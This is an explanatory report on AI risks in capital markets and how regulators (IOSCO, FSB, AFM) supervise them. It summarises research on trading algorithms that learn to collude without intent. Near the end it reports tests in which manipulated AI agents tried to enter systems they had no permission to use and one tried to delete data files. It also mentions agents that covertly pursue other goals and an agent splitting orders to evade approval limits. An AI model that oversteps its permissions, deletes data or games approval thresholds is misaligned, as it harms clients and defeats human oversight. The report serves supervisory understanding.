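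Seven months later, the FSB still found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect markets. This is weak reassurance, because only a limited number of the authorities it surveyed collected information on correlated trading, and some of that information came from asking firms to rank herding against other risks. Fewer than half collected any AI data every year, and none did so more often, although herding can start and end within minutes. No authority had a direct measure of how different firms' models interact. The FSB could suggest only proxies, such as the number of firms using each popular model. IOSCO's 2026 toolkit offered supervisors its own indicators.

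Indirect evidence suggests that shared AI tools or inputs can affect prices. The FSB cited a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. Apparently enough investors used one company's chatbot for its outages to show up in market data. This supports the concern about concentration, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT's users were making the same trades.

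The other example comes from *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator. In April 2025, an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 index of large US companies went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, before the White House denied the rumor. The AFM attributed the swing partly to trading models that had picked up the story. However, people who believed the post also had good reason to buy, and the AFM gave no figures separating their trades from the algorithms'.

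### How algorithms can learn to collude

Algorithms herd when they react in the same way to an outside signal, and collude when they learn to hold back from competing with each other. IOSCO wrote that multiple opaque models "will eventually learn to engage in collusive behavior" to maximize their profits, even if nobody intends it. Its main source for this was a January 2024 article in the trade publication Risk.net about one expert's warning. The academic research supports the more limited claim that certain learning algorithms collude under certain conditions.

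The most relevant study, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), simulates a market in which several traders have private information about an asset's value. Their buying pushes the price toward the true value, so the more they buy, the less they earn on each share.

An example with invented numbers shows why they would gain from restraint. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Each thousand shares they buy between them raises the price by $1, and all the shares trade at the final price.

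| Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 each | $8.00 | $16,000 each |
| 3,000 each | $6.00 | $18,000 each |
| 4,500 and 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

If both buy 4,000 shares, neither can gain by changing its order alone, so this is the competitive result. Both would earn more by buying 3,000, but then each is tempted to buy 4,500 at the other's expense. If the situation repeats, the other trader can respond to cheating by returning to 4,000 shares. The cheater then earns $16,000 a round instead of $18,000, so over two rounds it loses $4,000, more than the $2,250 it gained by cheating.

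Human traders might reach this arrangement by making a deal. The algorithms in Dou and colleagues' study sustained profits above the competitive level without any means of communicating or any instruction to cooperate. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each algorithm estimates how much every possible order earns in every situation. It usually places the order with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another.

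They did so in two ways. The first was a price-trigger strategy, in which an algorithm watches the price because it can't see its rivals' orders. If the price moves further than restrained trading would have moved it, the algorithm trades aggressively for a while, which makes it unprofitable for rivals to cheat by abandoning restraint. This works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise an accidental price movement looks like cheating. It also requires enough investors who do not respond to information about the asset's value.

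The algorithms can also learn to trade too cautiously through what Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning bias". Suppose an algorithm tries a large order just as random trades by others move the price against it. It records a poor result and stops placing large orders, so it never learns that they are profitable on average. If chance instead makes an order look too profitable, the algorithm keeps placing it, and later results correct the error. Fair Observer's account of the research describes this as a learning bias that the algorithms share. If they all trade less as a result, they all earn more, without any of them punishing the others.

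This restraint harms other investors. In the example, people who sell to the two traders receive $2 a share less than they would under competition. The price also moves only half the way to the true value instead of two thirds, so others can learn less from it about what the share is worth.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers say there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". This is a fair point about the word, but the other investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called. Authorities also find it harder to act when there is no agreement, because the laws were written for human conspiracies.

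The paper's setting is a more serious limitation. Yang (2025) noted, in discussion slides of the same title, that the paper examines how the algorithms behave once their learning has stabilized, in a trading game that repeats forever. Real markets change constantly, and new competitors may arrive before the algorithms' behavior stabilizes. The simulations show that collusion can arise without intent, but not how often it would happen in a real market.

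IOSCO thought the danger would grow if a few companies supplied most of the models and firms used them with similar data and goals. Under the same heading, it mentioned research on AI agents that covertly pursue goals other than the ones they were given.

### Is complex AI already trading at scale?

IOSCO called the risk of collusion theoretical because it had found no evidence "that complex AI systems currently are being used at scale in trading applications." That finding is surprising, given that 63% of its regulators had observed or expected AI in algorithmic trading. It also fits poorly with a study the AFM conducted in 2022, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*. IOSCO should have known of the study, since AFM staff belonged to its working group.

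The AFM surveyed and interviewed four firms that trade very quickly with their own money, according to its announcement, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. Between 80% and 100% of the firms' algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component.

In these systems, a model uses the order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders, to predict the price a moment ahead. Its inputs include the quantities on offer, the balance between buyers and sellers, and the recent price trend. It often has hundreds or thousands of inputs, many of them variations on the same few measures. A fixed program then acts on the prediction, for example by placing a buy order whenever the model predicts a rise.

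A model with a thousand inputs is complex by any ordinary standard, and 80% of a firm's algorithms is large scale. IOSCO's statement makes more sense if it refers only to systems that learn for themselves which trades to make. The AFM found no reinforcement learning at these firms. Their models learned from past examples to predict prices, and programmers had decided in advance how to act on each prediction. Such a model cannot learn to punish a rival, so the kind of collusion that Dou and colleagues simulated can fairly be called a theoretical risk.

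The same reasoning does not reduce the concern about herding, which requires only that many models make similar predictions from similar inputs. The AFM didn't study herding but considered it "not unlikely" because the models all used similar information from the order book. It also warned that a rival who knew which inputs mattered could place misleading orders to steer other firms' algorithms.

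Four firms are a small sample, and the AFM cautioned that they did not represent high-frequency trading in general. But a few specialized firms may do a lot of trading, and IOSCO's surveys did not measure volume. At least one order type in live markets, Nasdaq's Dynamic M-ELO, also uses reinforcement learning, although only to set how long an order waits.

In 2022, most of the Dutch firms thought reinforcement learning might become a promising technique for trading. The AFM thought it likely that a reinforcement learning algorithm would learn to manipulate the market if manipulation were profitable. As of April 2026, according to the AFM, fully autonomous trading by AI agents was still not widespread, and people generally still set the approvals and controls. *AI in the Dutch asset management sector*, published the same month, reported that fund managers were using AI mainly to gather information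 and analyze data. The AFM expected them to use it more to improve their trading strategies.

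## What firms and regulators were doing, and what IOSCO did next

Some financial firms told IOSCO that they already had controls on their AI. They had either extended their existing controls for data, models, compliance and suppliers, or set up separate AI governance with its own policies and procedures. IOSCO learned this from its roundtables and other studies, and did not say how many firms took each approach.

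### How firms governed their AI

Both kinds of firm had to deal with employees being able to use chatbots on their phones. Some warned that banning these tools would push staff to use them for work on personal devices, which could expose client data or breach client agreements. These firms instead offered employees a closed environment where they could try new tools without leaking data.

A single use of AI can also concern several departments. A client chatbot, for example, raises legal, compliance, privacy, cybersecurity and technical questions. So firms staffed their AI committees from across the organization, and often gave a senior role to a "Chief AI Officer". Some also set up a central team of specialists to write common standards for choosing, testing, monitoring and retiring AI systems.

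Firms supervised risky uses of AI more closely than harmless ones. When a model could give different answers to the same prompt, some firms appeared to check whether the possible harm stayed within acceptable limits, rather than whether the model met an exact specification. Nasdaq took a similar approach when it capped the waiting times its model could set.

Firms checked outside suppliers before and after signing a contract. Some kept an inventory of every vendor application that used AI and required a committee to approve each one. Some also found it useful to request independent audits of their suppliers.

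Larger firms' frameworks included some or all of eight principles: transparency, reliability, investor and market protection, fairness, security and privacy, accountability, risk management, and human oversight. The principles are so general that few firms would object to them, and some are hard to apply literally. For example, the human oversight principle is that AI should support human judgment and not replace it, but Nasdaq's model does not work that way.

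Firms also have a reason to describe their own governance favorably. A review by ASIC, the Australian markets regulator, provides a partial check on those descriptions. It covered 624 uses of AI, as of December 2023, at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. According to IOSCO's summary, ASIC found that most of the uses were quite cautious, but that some firms had gaps in how they assessed risks to consumers and that governance at some lagged behind their use of AI. Few of these firms resemble the trading businesses that IOSCO's members supervise, so the findings may not apply to those businesses.

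### Existing rules, guidance and AI-specific law

IOSCO sorted its members' regulatory approaches into three groups: existing rules, specific requirements or guidance on AI, and laws written for AI. A jurisdiction can use all three, as the European Union does.

Many existing rules are technology-neutral, meaning they govern an activity whatever tools a firm uses for it. In 2023, for example, Australia's regulator ASIC alleged that the insurer IAG had misled home insurance customers about their loyalty discounts. IAG's pricing process used a machine-learning model, and ASIC alleged that IAG could charge customers who were more likely to renew higher premiums before the discount.

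Suppose a customer would normally pay $1,000 and the insurer promises 10% off for loyalty. If the model predicts that the customer will renew anyway and raises the starting price to $1,100, the customer pays $990 instead of $900. A rule against misleading customers covers this whether a model or an employee sets the price.

The SEC used existing law in the same way against people and companies that made false claims about their use of AI. Its examiners also planned to check in 2025 whether firms described their AI accurately and had adequate policies for supervising it. Existing rules are less useful when AI causes harm in ways rule-makers did not foresee, such as through unintended collusion between trading algorithms.

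In May 2024, ESMA issued guidance on how existing rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, apply when firms use AI in providing those services to retail clients. The rules include the duty to act in the client's best interest. The guidance covers AI that supports investment advice, portfolio management, customer support, fraud detection, risk management and compliance.

Under this approach, a firm cannot excuse a robo-adviser's bias toward high-fee funds by saying that a neural network chose them, but the guidance does not make that bias easier to find.

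In December 2024, Canada's securities regulators issued similar guidance and asked whether they should change their approach to AI. That same month, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, reminded firms that existing obligations applied when they used AI. Hong Kong's securities regulator had issued a circular on generative language models in November 2024.

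The EU's AI Act, the best-known AI-specific law, applies across the economy and sets obligations for those who provide or deploy "high-risk" systems. IOSCO identified two high-risk uses in finance: assessing a person's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Neither includes trading, portfolio management or investment advice, so the Act's strictest financial provisions do not cover most of the uses that IOSCO's report describes.

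IOSCO gave five other examples of AI-specific frameworks, but only one, a 2022 Greek law, had been enacted. Japan had published guidelines for businesses, Brazil's bill was still before its legislature, and Australia was consulting on mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings. Canada's bill had lapsed when its Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. When IOSCO published its report, securities regulators were relying mostly on older rules and their own explanations of them.

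### What else regulators had done

Fifteen of 27 respondents had given firms oral or written guidance on AI, though a conversation with one firm could count as guidance. Six had offered a product trial, sample data or a testing environment, and none had waived a rule or granted an exemption for the use of AI. IOSCO did not explain the total of 27, which matches neither the 24 regulators that answered its survey nor the 30 respondents including self-regulatory organizations.

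All but one of the respondents had discussed AI with market participants, through surveys, roundtables or joint projects. Singapore's financial regulator, for example, worked with banks and technology companies to write a framework for the risks of generative AI.

Almost all the regulators that responded worked with other authorities in their own country, but only about a third mentioned working with authorities abroad, mainly through international forums and working groups. Limited cooperation across borders is a weakness because many financial firms buy AI from suppliers in other countries. Most respondents reported no difficulty cooperating, possibly because few had yet tried anything difficult, such as jointly investigating a supplier.

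Regulators mostly responded to AI-related scams with public warnings. Some regulators explained how the scams work, and others named particular operations. Switzerland's regulator, for example, warned about a website called ai-profit.com.

### From consultation to toolkit

At the roundtables, some participants wanted regulators to develop policy with the industry, and warned that new rules could add to the burden on firms that operate in several countries. Others asked for technology-neutral rules that focus on outcomes and are reviewed regularly. Some suggested building on voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

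IOSCO ended its 2025 report with four possible areas of further work:

- educating investors about AI-related fraud
- sharing information about the main risks
- cooperating in the supervision of firms and their key service providers, including in enforcement cases
- helping members apply existing standards through technical assistance and training

IOSCO appears not to have published a final version of the report. In May 2026 its board approved five reports for publication. These included the AI toolkit but no revised version of the 2025 report, according to Mondo Visione, which publishes financial market news. In the toolkit, IOSCO cited the consultation version as the "2025 AI Report". Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, called the 2025 report "a state of play report" in *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), an episode of IA talks AI, a podcast by the Investment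 Association, a trade body for British fund managers.

IOSCO wrote the toolkit for supervisors rather than firms. According to Regulation Tomorrow, it covers every type of AI, from older machine learning to AI agents, and every stage of a system's life. In *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman noted that the toolkit is meant to complement national frameworks, not replace them.

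Nathanail explained that IOSCO had kept to broad principles because AI changes so quickly that detailed instructions would soon be out of date. She also said regulators will never "out-innovate the market". IOSCO concluded that the aims of supervision were still right, but that supervisors needed new questions to pursue them. This was close to what some roundtable participants had asked for and what many IOSCO members were already doing. Under broad principles, however, two supervisors can ask a firm the same question and disagree about whether its answer is good enough.

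### The toolkit's three layers

The first layer sets out themes for supervisors to consider. Nathanail listed governance, model risk, disclosure to investors, risks to the market, cybersecurity and operational resilience.

The second layer contains questions in four areas, which supervisors can use when they visit a firm or review a whole group of firms. Nathanail's description of what a firm should be able to demonstrate suggests questions like these:

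- **Outsourcing and third parties:** How did the firm choose its supplier, did it understand what it was buying, and how does it monitor the model?
- **Disclosure:** What does the firm tell investors and regulators about its use of AI?
- **Governance:** Do the board and senior managers have the skills to understand the system, and can someone shut it down?
- **Record keeping and reporting:** If the people who work on a model leave, can their successors find out what decisions they made and why?

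How much a supervisor should scrutinize a firm's AI depends on where the firm uses it, how closely people oversee it and how much it could affect the market. A tool that summarizes internal memos needs less scrutiny than one that places orders. Nathanail said supervisors would still expect a human "somewhere in the chain" and a way to stop the system, like the kill switches and circuit breakers that markets already use.

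These questions make it harder for managers to claim later that they did not know what their AI was doing. But many of them are about whether a firm has followed a process. A firm can keep excellent records of a poor model, so supervisors still have to test the model's advice to find out whether it is good.

The third layer is a set of indicators for tracking the use of AI, overall and by type of firm. IOSCO based its example indicators on the uses its 2025 report had described in each sector. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) suggests data sources, including inspections, regular reporting, public documents and sector-wide surveys. These surveys could cover firms' inventories of AI systems, their spending on AI and their dependence on particular suppliers.

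Sector-wide data can reveal what no single inspection would. If a supervisor asks 50 brokers which company provides their main language model and 40 name the same one, the supervisor learns that one outage could affect most of the sector. Repeating the survey with the same questions would also show whether the concentration is growing.

Few supervisors were equipped to do much of this. IOSCO surveyed its members for the toolkit and found that they rarely used surveys to monitor AI. Only a few had tools to monitor markets in real time, and most did not use AI in their monitoring. IOSCO suggested that authorities could reduce the cost of real-time monitoring by sharing information across borders.

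### Who answers for a supplier's model

The podcast's host asked Nathanail whether financial firms and the companies that build AI models should share accountability. The argument for sharing it is that a model's developer knows more about the model than any customer does and is the only one who can fix many of its faults.

Nathanail rejected the idea. She compared a firm that uses an outside model to a fund manager that hires someone else to value its assets but remains responsible for the valuation. She also pointed out that the firm decides what data an AI system can use and how to use its output. She thought letting firms negotiate their responsibility away would be "a mistake for everyone".

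Her argument is strongest when the harm comes from a firm's own choices, such as letting a general-purpose chatbot recommend investments. It is weaker when the firm bought a model with a fault that no reasonable check would have found. Even then, holding the firm responsible gives it a reason to refuse products it cannot examine. But a small broker may have little choice if every available supplier withholds the same information.

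A contract could let the firm recover some of its losses from the supplier, but Nathanail said this would not protect it from its supervisor. The 2025 report had raised the possibility of closer cooperation over key service providers, but the toolkit covers only regulated entities, so its questions are for the firms that buy from those providers.

### Which risks became questions

The second layer is well suited to risks that a supervisor can examine inside one firm. It has a separate set of questions about reliance on suppliers, and opaque models and weak human oversight come up under disclosure, governance and record keeping.

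Cybersecurity scored highest of all the risks in the 2024 industry survey, but it is not one of the four areas. It is among the themes in the first layer, as are risks to the market. Supervisors can't easily ask a single firm about herding or collusion, so they would have to look for them in data from many firms.

The toolkit can do little about scams by outsiders, such as criminals who use deepfakes to sell worthless shares, because regulators do not supervise them. Investor education and enforcement matter more for this risk.

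After publishing the toolkit, IOSCO began to review how firms handle three of its four areas, namely governance, disclosure, and record keeping and reporting. The review leaves out the fourth, outsourcing, although firms had told IOSCO they had trouble getting information from their suppliers. IOSCO opened a survey for the review to all stakeholders until 26 June 2026, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

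### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

On 15 October 2026 the FSB published 12 voluntary practices addressed directly to financial institutions, whereas IOSCO wrote for supervisors. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists all 12.

Four of the FSB's twelve points apply to the whole organization. Its leadership should direct the use of AI, assign responsibility for it, include it in risk management, and update these arrangements as the technology changes. The other eight apply to individual systems and cover risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cybersecurity and suppliers. Much of this overlaps with IOSCO's six measures of 2021, although the FSB gave more attention to AI agents.

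The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), an industry group, had commented on the draft in July. GFMA (2026) broadly agreed with the FSB's account of the benefits and risks and welcomed its point that a firm can also create risks by not adopting AI.

In its June draft advice on agents, the FSB suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The final version dropped this idea and warned that AI reasons differently from people and may interpret its goals in unexpected ways, as the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026).

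The change makes sense because an AI agent may need limits spelled out that a manager can usually assume an employee will understand, such as not deleting client records when told to cut storage costs. It is better still to give the agent no permission to delete them. The FSB described tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

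The FSB also wanted firms to define in advance when an agent must stop and wait for human approval. One example in the June draft was a financial transaction above a certain size. A firm would also need to limit the total, because an agent that needed approval only for orders above $1 million could place 100 orders of $50,000 each and trade $5 million without approval.
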